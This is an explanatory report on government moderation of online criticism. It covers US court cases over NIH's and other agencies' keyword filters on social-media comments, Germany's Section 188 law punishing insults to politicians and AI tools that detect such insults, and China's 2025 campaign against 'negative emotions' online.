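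The animal-rights organisation People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued in September 2021 with two activists, Madeline Krasno and Ryan Hartkopf. Krasno had looked after monkeys in a University of Wisconsin laboratory as a student, and Hartkopf was an engineer. The case became *PETA v. Tabak*, named after Lawrence Tabak, who soon became NIH's acting director.

### The words on the list

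NIH's comment rules prohibited off-topic posts, profanity, threats, repetition and spam. The agency had too few staff to check comments by hand, so it relied mainly on lists of words, according to PETA and NIH's *Joint Stipulation of Facts* (2022). On Facebook, the author and the author's friends can still see a hidden comment. On Instagram, only the author and the page's owner can. Neither platform normally notifies the author. Hartkopf found out by looking at NIH's page from a second account. He then requested the lists under the Freedom of Information Act and received them within five days.

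According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Tabak* (2023), the Facebook list had about 100 entries, many of them swear words, drug names and parts of web addresses. The Instagram list had fewer than 30, nearly all related to animal testing. These are the entries on that subject, sorted by what they express:

| | Facebook | Instagram |
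| --- | --- | --- |
| Animals and research | monkey(s), monkies, primate(s), chimp(s), chimpanzee(s), marmoset(s), mouse, mice, hamster(s), cats, animal(s), the Spanish words gatos, animales and animalitos, sex experiments | animal(s), chimpanzee(s), chimps, monkey(s), experiment, test(ing), testing facility |
| People and organisations | PETA, PETALatino, Suomi, Harlow | PETA |
| Outrage or protest | cruel, cruelty, revolting, torment(ing), torture(s), torturing | hurt(ing), kill, stop, tortur(ing), #stopanimaltesting, #stoptesting, #stoptestingonanimals |

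Scientists who defend animal research and activists who attack it both write "mice", so the words in the first row can hide comments from either side. "Cruel" and "revolting" mostly hide comments from critics, because people who praise a laboratory rarely use them. (Suomi and Harlow are scientists whose experiments on monkeys PETA had campaigned against.) Some of the protest words on Instagram also have ordinary medical uses, so the filter would have hidden a comment asking whether a vaccine would hurt or whether a drug could kill cancer cells.

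The filter hid comments even when they were polite. In May 2021 a PETA employee thanked two scientists for their work on COVID vaccines, then asked why NIH was still wasting money on experiments that frighten monkeys. The filter hid her comment because it contained the word "monkey". Under a post about an Alzheimer's study in mice, Krasno wrote, "It's pretty messed up that you block conversation about animal testing", and the filter hid that too. When NIH posted about post-traumatic stress disorder, she replied that she had developed it after working in a primate laboratory that NIH funded. The filter also hid this reply, but it appeared when she retyped it with spaces between the letters of the blocked words.

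Some abusive comments contained none of the filtered keywords. One person wrote "burn in hell elizabeth #animalabuser", which NIH took to refer to one of its scientists, Elisabeth Murray. To protect staff from abuse, a filter would have had to hide that comment but not the question about the monkeys.

Three months after PETA sued, NIH took the organisation's name and the three hashtags off its lists. It kept the other words.

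### Three comments

Here is what the filter did, or would have done, with three comments:

| Comment | Post | Listed word | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Animal testing on zebrafish is cruel" | Instagram photo of the eye of an anaesthetised zebrafish | animal, testing | Hidden |
| "BRING BACK CHRIS CUOMO" | Facebook post about brain activity | None | Visible |
| "This gives our family hope. Please never stop this research!" | Instagram post about caring for a parent with Alzheimer's | stop | Hidden |

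The first is an example from the appeals court's opinion in *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Lawrence Tabak* (Garcia, 2024). The court thought that "cruel" would also trigger the filter. That word was only on the Facebook list, but one match is enough to trigger the filter. The second is a real comment about a television presenter, and the third is invented.

All three results are wrong under NIH's own rule against off-topic posts. Whether a comment is off topic depends on the post above it, and the filter did not take that post into account. Choosing the keywords more carefully would not have solved this, because "animal" is relevant under a picture of a zebrafish and usually irrelevant under a tribute to public servants.

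### Why the trial court upheld the filter

When an American government agency restricts speech on its own property, courts first decide what kind of forum the property is. Streets and parks are traditional public forums. Any other place that the government deliberately opens to general debate is a designated public forum. In both, a rule that singles out speech for its content must serve a compelling interest and go no further than necessary. A limited public forum is a place opened only to certain groups or subjects, such as the part of a school board meeting where parents may comment on the agenda. There the government may exclude other subjects if its rules are reasonable given the forum's purpose. It may not discriminate between viewpoints in any of the three kinds of forum.

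The classification therefore determined how much NIH had to justify. PETA argued that the comment threads were designated public forums because NIH had left up so many off-topic comments that it wasn't really enforcing its rule. Judge Beryl Howell disagreed in March 2023. She thought that publishing the rules in advance and trying to enforce them was enough for a limited public forum. If courts demanded perfect enforcement, agencies might close their comment sections, and everyone would have less opportunity to speak.

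She also considered the filter reasonable. Under the post about Alzheimer's, most comments were about animal testing, many demanding "FREE THE BEAGLES", and a tribute to caregivers was lost among them. In an earlier NIH discussion on Twitter, a woman complained that PETA's messages had made her miss information about Alzheimer's important to her family. NIH's posts could attract hundreds of comments (one had 576), too many for its staff to review. The activists could still criticise NIH on their own pages.

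The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the filter did not discriminate by viewpoint. Words like "animal" and "torture" identified a subject, animal testing, which NIH was entitled to exclude even though nearly everyone who raised it held the same opinion. On this reasoning, a rule isn't biased merely because most of the burden falls on one side. The filter in the opening example, under which the government's critics lost more than twice as large a share of their posts, would pass the same test as long as nobody had designed it to have that effect.

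Howell was right that a flood of comments can silence people too. Someone who wants to discuss caring for a parent with dementia may give up after scrolling through fifty demands about beagles. But the filter was a poor remedy, because "beagles" was not on the list, so those demands stayed visible. The activists' own pages are not much of a substitute for NIH's page either. PETA's followers already know what PETA thinks of animal testing, and the activists wanted to reach people who follow NIH and may not know that it funds such research.

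### Why the appeals court struck it down

On 30 July 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reversed the decision. It agreed that the comment threads were limited public forums and that NIH could try to keep off-topic comments from distracting or overwhelming people who wanted to discuss the post. But the court found that an agency that restricts such comments needs a sensible basis for doing so and standards that its staff can apply, and that NIH had neither.

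A good part of the NIH posts in evidence showed animals or described research on them. NIH's lawyers conceded that comments about animal testing would be on topic under the zebrafish post, but argued that a reasonable rule may block slightly more than it should. The judges thought this argument wrongly treated the zebrafish post as an exception. They wrote that calling animal testing off topic everywhere "defies common sense".

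NIH had also never defined "off-topic" for the public, for its moderators or in court, so moderators had only their experience to go by. This matters in borderline cases. Suppose NIH praises a researcher for a study that involved no animals, but most of her other work involves animal experiments. Whether a comment about that other work is off topic depends on whether the post is about the researcher or the study. Howell had excused the blocking of PETA's name as the work of an overzealous employee, but the appeals court saw it as confirmation that employees lacked proper guidance.

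The filter was also inflexible. In 2003 the Supreme Court had accepted pornography filters on public library computers, partly because readers could ask a librarian to unblock a wrongly blocked site. NIH offered nothing similar. It didn't restore on-topic comments, turn off the filter when it posted about animals, or routinely review its keyword lists. Commenters didn't know their comments had been hidden, so they could hardly ask for a correction.

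Finally, Garcia objected that blocking words like "torture" and "cruel" skewed the discussion "sharply" against people who wanted NIH to stop funding animal testing. The right to criticise the government is central to the First Amendment, and a filter that targets critics' words could distort public debate about NIH's work. But the court had already found the rule unreasonable, so it did not decide whether the keywords also amounted to viewpoint discrimination. The judgment therefore doesn't establish that a filter is unlawful whenever it hides more criticism than praise.

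The two courts also read the evidence of disruption differently. Howell thought the slogans had obviously spoiled some threads. The D.C. Circuit found no evidence that comments about animal testing had materially disrupted NIH's efforts to communicate with citizens. Material disruption seems to require more than crowded threads and a few annoyed readers. An agency would find it easier to defend a filter if it had kept a record of the harm the filter is meant to prevent.

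The Knight Institute's *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Tabak*, a page by lawyers who represented PETA, reports that NIH's parent department also filtered comments by keyword, blocking every comment that contained "monkey". The plaintiffs later dropped their claims against the department so the appeal could proceed, and the court never ruled on that filter.

### Insults to the police

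NIH said that it was filtering comments by topic, but other agencies have filtered insults. The Arkansas State Police set the profanity filter on its Facebook page to the strongest level and added its own words, including "pig", "pigs", "copper" and "jerk". Drew Tanner, who was in a dispute with a state trooper, lost four comments that used "pig", "douche" or "douche bag". The police also blocked him from the page for swearing at its administrators in a private message.

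In *Tanner v. Ziegenhorn* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas treated the police's comment section as a designated public forum, so the police had to meet a stricter test than NIH. The judge still accepted that they could filter obscenities, because children read the page. He rejected the filter's strongest setting because the police did not know which words it blocked, and so could hardly show that the restriction was narrow. The officer in charge had tried hard to find out and failed.

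The judge could see no explanation for including "pig", "pigs", "copper" and "jerk" on the list except viewpoint discrimination. A jury had already found that the police did not delete Tanner's comments because of his opinions, and the judge accepted that finding. But he held that the list was biased because the people who compiled it had chosen words with anti-police connotations. An employee can apply a biased list in good faith, which is one reason looking for bad intentions will miss much of the problem with automated moderation.

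The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ordered the police to unblock Tanner and develop a narrower filter. Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows these cases, calls the questions this result raises "interesting, but troubling" in *Does the First Amendment Permit Government Actors to Manage Social Media Comments?* (2021), because they affect any agency that wants to allow comments at all. Not all such cases end the same way. *Government Agencies Can’t Use Dumb Word Filters to Screen Social Media Comments* (Goldman, 2024) also lists *Sgaggio v. De Young*, in which a police department was allowed to remove comments that called officers "pigs".

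### The university that blocked "shame on"

Krasno had also sued her old university, the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its Instagram filter included "animal testing" and "lab", as well as "monsters", "rot in hell", "shame on" and "you guys are sick". On Facebook it blocked "barbaric" and "monkeys", among other words. The university also restricted Krasno's Instagram account for about four months, which hid everything she wrote on its page. Hers was the only account it had restricted.

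The university did not apply its off-topic rule equally. Under a post about the university's dairy cows, staff hid Krasno's call to stop exploiting animals but left a comment from someone who hoped to be admitted the following year. Under a post about a dog receiving cancer treatment at the university's veterinary hospital, Krasno contrasted the compassion shown to the dog with the fate of the animals in the university's laboratories. The university hid that comment too, and did not dispute in court that it was on topic.

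On 1 August 2025 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, ruled for Krasno by two votes to one. In *Madeline Krasno v. Jennifer Mnookin*, Pryor (2025) followed the D.C. Circuit on reasonableness, then decided the question that court had left open. The majority held that the university had discriminated against Krasno's viewpoint, because its keywords were ones that opponents of animal testing could be expected to use and because it had hidden an on-topic comment. The majority reached this conclusion even though the list also contained unrelated words, such as "trump" and "biden". The ruling goes further than *Tabak* because the court treated the words on a list as evidence of bias. The court also relied on the hidden comment about the dog, so a list alone might not be enough in the next case.

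Judge Frank Easterbrook dissented. He compared the comments to readers' letters in the university's alumni magazine. An editor may refuse every letter about animal research, he reasoned, because the magazine is the university's own speech, and a government may choose its own message. Easterbrook saw no reason for the rule to change when the university moves to Facebook and uses software to select comments. He also warned that the university might now close its comments altogether, or publish only those it likes, which would help neither Krasno nor anyone else.

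Goldman (2025), in *University of Wisconsin-Madison Censored Animal-Rights Activist on Instagram and Facebook*, calls the dissent "terrible". The majority answered that Facebook comments, unlike letters an editor picks one by one, appear without any decision by the university. If merely having a policy turned other people's comments into government speech, no court could review such a policy. Readers also know that a magazine prints only some of its letters, but someone who scrolls through 179 comments without finding any criticism may conclude that hardly anyone objects. A hidden filter is therefore much more likely than a letters page to mislead the public about its own opinion.

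### Whose page is it?

NIH's pages clearly belonged to the government, but many officials use one account for both private and public business. The city manager of Port Huron, Michigan, posted about both his family and his work on a Facebook page, where he deleted critical comments and blocked their author. The Supreme Court ruled in the resulting case, *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), that the First Amendment applies if the official had actual authority to speak for the government on the matter and purported to use it in the post. Henning (2026) summarises this test for Wisconsin's legislators in *Developments in Constitutional Law*.

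The test applies to each post separately, however the account is labelled. If a mayor uses her legal powers to announce a road closure on her personal page, she may therefore be barred from deleting complaints about it, although she can delete any comment under her holiday photos. Blocking a person is riskier than deleting a comment because a block covers every post on the page, including the official ones. The same is presumably true of a keyword filter.

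### What agencies may still hide

As of March 2026, the Supreme Court had not decided whether the distinctions between forums apply to officials' social media, so the answer depended partly on which court heard the case. Henning advises officials to publish clear, viewpoint-neutral rules and to avoid keyword filters that may exclude people with a particular opinion.

Agencies still have considerable room to moderate comments. They can remove true threats, which the First Amendment does not protect. They can probably filter a short list of obscenities, as the judge in *Tanner* allowed, and neither PETA nor Krasno challenged the rules against profanity. They can keep comments on topic if they define the topic and apply the definition to everyone. They can also avoid choosing between comments by turning them off. Two school-board members came close to doing that with keyword filters that blocked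 practically every comment, one of which listed around 2,000 common words. The appeals court in their case held that the filters had turned their pages into limited public forums, though the Supreme Court later set that decision aside on other grounds. An agency may be on safer legal ground if it silences everyone than if it silences a few critics, which creates a bad incentive.

Agencies' published rules differ in how far they meet these requirements. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) welcomes all viewpoints but asks that comments be relevant to the specific post, and its ban on spam covers one user's repeated comments on an unrelated topic. This ban addresses the flood of slogans more directly than blocking the word "animal" does. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also ties relevance to the specific post, but in *Social Media* it reserves the right to delete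 comments that are "inappropriate or offensive", a phrase that could cover most angry criticism. In September 2026, NIH still prohibited off-topic posts and did not define "off-topic".

A language-model reviewer could compare each comment with the post above it, which would meet the objection that keyword filters ignore context. The agency would still have to define "off-topic" in its instructions to the model, and could write them to favour its supporters. Such a system might also strengthen the agency's legal position. Pryor treated the comments in Wisconsin as private speech partly because the filter worked passively and did not evaluate what people meant. She wrote that the comments could more reasonably count as the university's own speech if staff screened them all in advance and published only those that suited its image. A model could do that screening at little expense. A court that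 accepted the argument might then give an agency more freedom to exclude its critics because its screening was thorough.

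## Germany's law on insulting politicians and the software that finds the insults

In Germany, a person who posts an angry comment about a politician may be prosecuted for it. Section 185 of the Criminal Code makes it a crime to insult anyone, and Section 188 raises the maximum penalty when the target is a politician. An American agency that dislikes a comment can at most try to hide it or block the person who wrote it. German police recorded 4,792 investigations under Section 188 in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2022. Software can add to that number by finding insults that the politician would otherwise never have read.

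### What Section 188 punishes

As the law professor Kubiciel explains in *§ 188 StGB* (2026), Section 188 only raises the penalty for three existing offences: insult, defamation (spreading a damaging claim that the speaker cannot prove) and slander (spreading one that the speaker knows to be false). It doesn't criminalise any speech that would otherwise be legal. The offender must have acted in public, at a meeting or by distributing content. The target must be active in politics, including local politics, and the motive must relate to the target's public position. The offence must also be capable of making the target's public work considerably harder. An insult that meets all these conditions carries a fine or up to three years in prison, compared with up to two years for other public insults. Slander that meets them carries at least six months in prison.

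The rule goes back to an emergency decree of 1931, when smears against politicians were helping to discredit the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy. Parliament moved it into the Criminal Code in 1951. Until 2021 it covered defamation and slander, which are claims of fact, but not insults. Kubiciel thinks German law on political speech has to reconcile the need to protect criticism of the state, which Germans learned from the Nazi period, with the lesson from Weimar that enemies of democracy can use free speech to ruin its representatives.

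In 2021 parliament extended the provision to insults, as part of a law against right-wing extremism and hate crime. It also let prosecutors act without a complaint from the politician if they see a public interest, and under official guidelines there usually is one. DW's *Germany could scrap law banning insults against politicians* (2026) traces the change partly to the murder of Walter Lübcke, a Christian Democrat (CDU) whom a right-wing extremist shot in 2019. Lübcke had faced years of online hatred for defending the admission of refugees.

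Lawmakers also wanted to protect mayors and councillors. HateAid's *Hass, Gewalt & Lügen im Netz sind nicht Teil des Jobs* (2026), a guide for people active in local politics, cites a survey in which 40% of mayors said that they or people close to them had been insulted, threatened or physically attacked because of the mayor's work. Among people in local politics more widely, 13% had thought about withdrawing out of concern for their own or their family's safety. These figures mix insults with threats, which are a separate crime, but they help to explain why prosecutors are allowed to act without a complaint from the victim. A village mayor may be reluctant to file a complaint against a neighbour.

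### From a post to a penalty

An investigation can begin when police officers come across a comment themselves. Anyone can also send a post to a reporting centre run by a state or a nonprofit. Some of these centres are trusted flaggers, whose reports platforms must prioritise under EU law. Staff forward posts that look criminal to the police, often to the Federal Criminal Police Office, which tries to identify the author and passes the case to the state responsible. Politicians can also file complaints themselves, some with help from software.

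The start-up So Done, founded by the politician Franziska Brandmann, offers such help by using AI to filter out punishable comments (Pretsch, 2025, *Using AI to combat hate speech*). This can spare people from reading hundreds of hateful messages to find the few worth reporting. It can also produce far more complaints than an offended politician would file unaided. Kubiciel mentions a widespread belief, which he treats as an assumption, that some top politicians have agencies search for criminal comments and report them wholesale without checking.

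The risk to lawful criticism depends heavily on who checks the software's matches and how the company earns its money. A lawyer who discards lawful comments before anyone files a complaint protects the critics as well as the client. But if the company earned a share of every payment, it would have a reason to keep doubtful matches. Neither point is well documented for So Done, and it isn't clear which politicians have used it.

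Government figures on these complaints are incomplete. The federal government told parliament that ministries had recorded 31 criminal complaints for ministers since September 2024, 24 of them at the defence ministry (Bundesregierung, 2025). That is very few compared with the thousands of investigations, but it leaves out complaints that ministers filed through other offices. The Bundestag office of Robert Habeck, the Green economy minister, handled all of his from July 2024. The defence ministry didn't know the outcome of 18 of its 24 complaints, so politicians who report lawful comments may never learn of their mistake.

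After investigating, prosecutors can drop the case outright, drop it in return for a payment, or take it to court. For minor offences they often ask a judge for a penal order. This is a written conviction issued without a trial, and it becomes final unless the accused objects within two weeks.

A platform can delete a post because of a toxicity score and leave the author to appeal afterwards. In Germany, software may find the insult, but only a court can convict the author, who can challenge the verdict up to the Constitutional Court. This protects critics against mistakes better than any platform does. But the remaining mistakes are more serious, because they can lead to a criminal conviction rather than a deleted post. Some of the harm comes before the verdict, when police question suspects or search their homes. A penal order resembles platform moderation more than a trial does, because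 the judge decides from the file without hearing the accused.

### What the figures count

German media report two sets of police figures, which are easy to confuse:

| Year | Investigations under Section 188 | Offences against political representatives and party members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | about 1,400 | |
| 2023 | about 2,600 | 2,790 |
| 2024 | 4,439 | 3,690 |
| 2025 | 4,792 | 5,140 |

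Brussels Signal's *Germany sees record number of ‘criminal’ insults against politicians* gives the Section 188 figures for 2024 and 2025, and the 2023 figure is calculated from the increase of almost 85% that it reports. The 2022 figure comes from *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Abschaffung des § 188 des Strafgesetzbuches* (Brandner, Fetsch and colleagues, 2026), a bill by the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) to repeal Section 188. DW reports the wider count of offences.

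In 2024, the wider count was smaller than the number of investigations under Section 188, even though it includes more than insults. The two series must therefore use different definitions or recording rules, so subtracting one from the other would not give the number of threats and attacks. Between 2024 and 2025, Section 188 investigations rose by 8%, while the wider count rose by 39%.

Reporting centres, search software and a police force that gives hate crime priority would all increase the number of investigations even if people were no ruder than before. Kubiciel points out that courts have interpreted Section 188 broadly since it entered the Criminal Code, which caused little trouble while there were hardly any cases. Better detection can make the law affect thousands of people without any change in its wording.

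Few investigations end in a conviction. In 2023, Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg together had 664 investigations and 90 convictions, or about 14%. If a politician reported 500 comments found by software, and each led to an investigation, about 70 people would be convicted at that rate and 430 would not. Not all of the 430 would be innocent. Prosecutors drop some cases as trivial or in return for a payment, and convictions often come in a later year than the investigation. Kubiciel takes the low rate as a sign that prosecutors and courts correct mistakes made earlier in the process. He also acknowledges the burden on people who have to defend lawful comments, and thinks such cases damage trust in the justice system.

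Insult law is used mostly in cases that don't involve politicians. Police recorded about 250,000 offences against people's honour in 2024, and less than 2% fell under Section 188.

### How the Constitutional Court tells insult from criticism of power

The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) restated its test for insults in *1 BvR 986/25* on 11 December 2025. The case concerned a retired police officer who had emailed his son's school in 2021 to protest against its COVID rules. In one email he promised to hold officials to account for supporting "fascistoid orders". In another he told the headteacher that people like him had always been the system's greatest supporters, and that he hoped public offices would be cleansed of fascists more thoroughly than last time. A court fined him €5,600 for insult under Section 185, and two higher courts upheld the conviction. The headteacher was an official,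 not a politician, but the test also matters for Section 188, which applies only if there is a punishable insult.

Judges must first establish what the words mean to an unbiased and reasonable audience. They must read each phrase in the context that readers could see. If the words or circumstances allow a harmless reading, judges need sound reasons to reject it before they convict. The lower courts had failed to do this with the first email, in which "fascistoid" described the orders, which the headteacher had not made.

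If the words do attack someone's honour, judges normally have to weigh that harm against the speaker's freedom. They may skip this step only if the words attack human dignity, are so taboo that they are insulting in any context, or amount to abusive criticism ("Schmähkritik"). Criticism becomes abusive when it mainly disparages a person and is no longer about an issue, so excessive or even vicious criticism does not automatically qualify. The second email was a personal attack, but it was part of a message about school rules, so the lower courts should have weighed the harm against the speaker's freedom.

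Judges give special weight to speech that criticizes power, so citizens may attack officials in personal and accusing terms for the way they use theirs. But officials don't have to put up with every insult. The BVerfG reasons, as supporters of Section 188 do, that people will take part in public life only if the law protects them sufficiently. Judges also consider how widely the words spread, whether the speaker wrote in the heat of the moment, and whether the dispute concerns the public or only the speaker's own interests.

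The Constitutional Court found that freedom of expression includes the freedom to express one's sense of injustice emotionally. The regional court had counted it against the father that he was educated and could easily have chosen other words. The Constitutional Court rejected this argument because the right to criticise power doesn't depend on whether a milder expression was available. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with using a language model to soften angry tweets without the writers' consent.

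The Court sent the case back without declaring the second email legal. It told the lower court to consider that only the school had received the email, but also that the father had time to think when he wrote it. BVerfG's *1 BvR 2721/24* (2025) went against the speaker, leaving in place a conviction for abusing women politicians on a YouTube channel, partly because the complaint had not dealt properly with the standards for art and satire.

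This test is difficult for software, even for a language-model reviewer that has the whole conversation. The Constitutional Court does not prescribe the result of the weighing, so two courts may reach different results without either violating the constitution. A program that marks a comment as punishable is only predicting what a court would decide.

### "Moron", "lying Fritz" and Pinocchio

In 2024 Stefan Niehoff, a pensioner in Bavaria, shared an image on X that called Habeck a "Schwachkopf" ("moron"). According to Brussels Signal, a state reporting centre forwarded the post to the police. On 6 August a court in Bamberg approved a search of Niehoff's home, and on 12 November officers arrived early in the morning and took his tablet. Habeck also pressed charges.

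DW reports that Niehoff had also used banned far-right symbols, a separate offence that critics often leave out when they describe the case as a police raid over a single word. This makes him less sympathetic, but prosecutors used Section 188 to justify the search, so it has to be judged by the insult, and for that it looks disproportionate. The police waited three months to search, which suggests that they saw no urgent danger. Niehoff died in January 2026, before a court had decided his appeal against a later fine.

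In October 2025, police in Heilbronn announced on Facebook that there would be a no-fly zone during a visit by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, and people insulted him in the comments. The police passed 38 cases to prosecutors without needing a report, and the chancellor and his office say they had not filed any complaint. A bill by Brandner and colleagues, whose party has campaigned against Section 188 for years, lists several of the outcomes.

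*Koalition streitet über Abschaffung von Paragraf 188* (2026) reports that a user who called Merz "Lügenfritz" ("lying Fritz") received a penal order with a fine of 30 daily rates, or about €2,000. In Germany, the number of daily rates depends on the seriousness of the offence and the amount of each on the offender's income, so the 30 is a better guide to the court's view than the €2,000. Someone who gave Merz an obscene nickname reportedly also received 30 daily rates. Another user, who called him a "Lackaffe" (roughly, a conceited dandy), paid €100 and the case was over.

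Heilbronn's police also investigated a pensioner for calling Merz "Pinocchio". Prosecutors dropped that case because they considered the comment free speech. "Lügenfritz" should arguably be treated the same way, since both nicknames accuse the chancellor of lying. It is hardly a taboo word, and the accusation concerns his politics, because many conservative voters think he broke his campaign promises.

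The prosecutors argued that "Lügenfritz" could undermine Merz's integrity by stirring up aggression. But that argument could apply to most harsh criticism, and a single comment under a police notice is unlikely to make a chancellor's work considerably harder. The fine therefore looks like a mistake under the Constitutional Court's test. A penal order makes such mistakes more likely, because nobody argues for the accused unless the accused objects.

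Another case depended on whether a picture was a joke. In February 2024 David Bendels, the editor of the online outlet *Deutschland-Kurier*, posted a photomontage of Interior Minister Nancy Faeser holding a sign that read "I hate freedom of speech". The local court in Bamberg thought that an unbiased reader would not recognise the picture as a fake. It treated the sign as a deliberately false claim of fact and gave Bendels a suspended sentence of seven months, close to the six-month minimum for slander under Section 188. In January 2026, nine months after the conviction, the regional court overturned it and found that the post was neither slander nor an insult.

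There is no evidence that search software started any of these cases. A reporting centre was involved in Niehoff's, and the police found the Heilbronn comments on their own page. So far, we can learn more from these cases about how officials handle the insults they receive than about software that looks for them.

### The dispute over reform

Jens Spahn, then leader of the CDU/CSU group in parliament, said in January 2026 that Section 188 had created the impression that the powerful had made "a special law for themselves". Several law professors object that the section reverses the Constitutional Court's reasoning, because it exposes criticism of power, which deserves the most protection, to the harshest penalty.

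Kubiciel replies that this argument omits the Constitutional Court's test, which courts must apply first. Under that test, politicians already have to tolerate more than other people, and Section 188 only affects speech that fails it. He describes the law correctly, but he also blames the best-known errors on police and prosecutors who disregarded these limits. A law that singles out politicians for protection may encourage officials to disregard them.

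Isaak Schumann, a lawyer, told DW he thinks the general offences are sufficient. In his experience, the law mainly serves top politicians, not the local ones parliament wanted to protect. Carmen Wegge, the legal-policy spokeswoman of the Social Democrats (SPD), defends the law as a weapon against organised hate campaigns. She points to some 200,000 unpaid local politicians and says parties find it increasingly hard to recruit candidates.

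Kubiciel adds a practical argument. If Section 188 no longer covered insults, prosecutors could tell victims to bring a private prosecution instead. A minister can afford one, but a mayor often has neither the money nor the time, and bringing the case personally may attract even more hatred.

Germany's justice ministers proposed a compromise at a meeting on 11 and 12 June 2026. Their resolution, the Justizministerkonferenz's *Reform des strafrechtlichen Ehrschutzes für Personen des politischen Lebens* (2026), says that the 2021 change has caused uncertainty and can give the impression that the state punishes criticism of those in government especially severely. The ministers want to keep the higher penalty for insults against local politicians and to consider whether prosecuting those cases should require a complaint. Insults against national and state politicians would again fall under Section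 185, which allows prosecutors to act only if the target complains.

That rule would have prevented the "Lügenfritz" fine, since Merz had not complained. It would not have helped Bendels, because the compromise covers only insults and Section 188 would still punish slander against ministers more severely.

In a Forsa poll from early June, 58% of Germans wanted to keep Section 188 and 38% wanted to scrap it. Some may not have realized that insulting politicians would still be a crime under Section 185 if Section 188 were scrapped. The news.de report *Umfrage* nevertheless presented the result as support for keeping such insults a crime.

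Politicians are more willing than the public to give up the law. MOZ's *Beleidigung von Politikern* reports that almost all parties now favour repeal but that the SPD, which governs with the CDU/CSU, is blocking it. Wegge told DW that the SPD might accept a requirement for a complaint.

Parliament has the final say, and it rejected an earlier AfD repeal bill in January 2026. Every other parliamentary group voted against that bill, according to The European Conservative's *German MPs Vote to Keep Law Criminalising Insults Against Politicians*. The AfD introduced its second bill on 9 June, a few days before the justice ministers agreed on their compromise. In mid-August, Ведомости's *В Германии могут отменить запрет на оскорбление политиков* (2026), citing Politico, reported that German parties were still considering repeal.

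Requiring a complaint would restrain police who act on their own initiative, as in Heilbronn. It would do little about search software, which makes complaints easier to file, because a politician could meet the requirement by signing 500 of them unread. Kubiciel therefore wants top politicians to stop reporting posts in bulk just because employees, agencies or the police have shown them the posts. He also thinks agencies that search for criminal comments should know the constitutional limits.

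## China's 2025 campaign against negative emotions online

On 22 September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, began a two-month campaign against the "malicious incitement of negative emotions". A post could now count as a violation without attacking anyone, because the campaign covered posts that merely made life look hopeless. An insult case in Germany, by comparison, requires a victim and a court finding that the words went too far.

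The 2025 campaign was one of a series called Qinglang ("clear and bright"). Wang (2025), in *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'*, explains that the first, in 2016, mainly targeted illegal content such as fraud and child pornography, and that the CAC now runs several a year on much vaguer themes. Confino (2023), in *China's fears over the economy and its Gen Z 'lying flat'*, describes a campaign against short videos that had already covered pessimistic posts.

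### The four targets and the official case

These are the campaign's targets, with examples from Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments*, a summary of the official notice:

| Target | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Antagonism between groups | Using news events to stigmatise people by gender or region; urging fans to insult others or report them en masse; doxxing (publishing someone's private details) |
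| Fear and anxiety | Fake disaster reports and government announcements; economic rumours passed off as inside information; fake experts who sell courses to worried people |
| Online violence and hostility | Gory footage; videos of animal abuse or self-harm; AI-generated clips that glamorise violence |
| Excessive pessimism | Claims that hard work or education is useless; exaggerating isolated bad cases; memes that encourage people to belittle themselves |

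Platforms had to inspect their own services, including comments, trending topics and recommendations, and close any loopholes. The CAC told its local offices to strictly punish platforms, accounts and influencer agencies for serious violations. It also asked the public to report offenders.

The official justification was that some people stir up bad feeling for profit. The state broadcaster CCTV wrote that real fatigue and anxiety deserve respect, but that nobody should amplify them for traffic, according to Kuo's *Cheer up, or else. China cracks down on the haters and cynics*. Another state-media commentary, quoted in Liu's *China's internet censors have a new target*, warned that divisive posts can cause panic and conflict offline. That fear had some basis, since a series of attacks on strangers had shaken the country in 2024.

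Many governments would want to stop much of what is on the list. Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* describes organised troll groups in which a core team picks the victims, senior members teach doxxing, and angry young people harass the victims online and offline. Someone whose address is shared in such a group may well stop posting, so a campaign against doxxing can protect speech. Fake experts who frighten parents into buying courses also do harm.

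But these offences consist of an act, such as publishing an address, or a falsehood, such as forging an announcement, while the fourth target requires neither. Its timing also suited the government, because unemployment among 16-to-24-year-olds, excluding students, had reached 18.9% in August. David Bandurski, who directs the research group China Media Project, told Kuo that the leadership worries such gloom might spread.

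### Whom the censors penalised

Most foreign coverage concentrated on three influencers, Hu Chenfeng, Zhang Xuefeng and Lan Zhanfei. The other accounts in this table attracted less attention:

| Account | Typical posts | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hu Chenfeng | Poverty, the cost of living and class differences | Removed from several platforms, still absent in December 2025 |
| Zhang Xuefeng | Blunt advice on which degrees lead to jobs | Restricted for about a month |
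| Lan Zhanfei | Travel and the pleasures of staying single | Temporary suspension |
| Fangzhang | Comedy and feuds with other influencers | Banned |
| "Lying flat" bloggers | Living cheaply without a regular job | Several removed in the weeks before the campaign |

Hu came closest to political criticism. Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* (2025) describes a 2023 video in which he met a 78-year-old woman whose only regular income was a monthly pension of 107 yuan (about $15). He took her to a supermarket, where the money bought rice, flour, eggs and a few pork chops. The video did not attack any officials, but viewers asked how such poverty could exist after the government had declared victory over it. Censors removed the video within hours. By 2025 Hu was better known for calling anything good "Apple" and anything shoddy "Android". A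 blog run by the Communist Party in Zhejiang province condemned this as divisive and harmful to Chinese manufacturers.

Zhang argued that students from poor families stood little chance in fields like finance without connections. He was hardly a dissident, since he sat in a provincial people's congress and promised in a leaked video that his company would donate 100 million yuan if China went to war over Taiwan. Some observers think this promise, rather than his pessimism, got him into trouble. Wang and Global Voices report that platforms banned him, whereas Index on Censorship says they only stopped him gaining followers. His accounts were back to normal on 22 October, and in his first livestream afterwards he said that every university subject had great potential.

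Fangzhang's ban best fits the official justification for the campaign. According to Global Voices, he lost his accounts for cyberbullying a female video blogger and an anti-fraud blogger.

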